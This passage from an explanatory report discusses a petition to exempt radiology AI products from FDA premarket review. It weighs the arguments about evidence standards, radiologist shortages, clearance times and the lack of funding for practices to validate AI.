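The college also suggested that if only doctors qualified to read images alone may use a product, the FDA could accept the product's standalone accuracy in place of proof that it improves their reading. This is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because the radiologists who used CAD in American screening were also qualified to read alone, and they did no better with it.

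### The dispute over the bar

Those who consider the bar too low cite the shortage of prospective evidence. In its comments on the petition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) noted that most imaging models are trained only on retrospective data. It objected that the exemption would have covered entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, as well as small changes to existing ones. Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it.

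One argument against stricter requirements is that radiologists are scarce. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI innovation gap* cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It adds that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and blames regulation for the gap with other countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

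Patients do lose something when a tool that works is delayed, but review before sale does not look like the main obstacle in the US. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025. Harrison.ai's own triage software took 95 days from submission to decision while the company's petition was pending (FDA, 2026). That is one case, and the 95 days exclude the time the company spent gathering evidence, which may be the larger burden.

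Payment may matter more. The American College of Radiology says that American practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Its members feared that an exemption would shift the work of ensuring safety onto them without funding it. Large institutions might be able to do that work, but small and community practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

The scarcity argument is strongest where nobody is available to read an X-ray, which is the case Rajpurkar and colleagues made for CheXNet. The petition would not have helped in those places, because it would have exempted only products for users who can interpret images without them. Software that works without a radiologist would need evidence for that use, and a reader test showing that radiologists improve with its help does not provide it.
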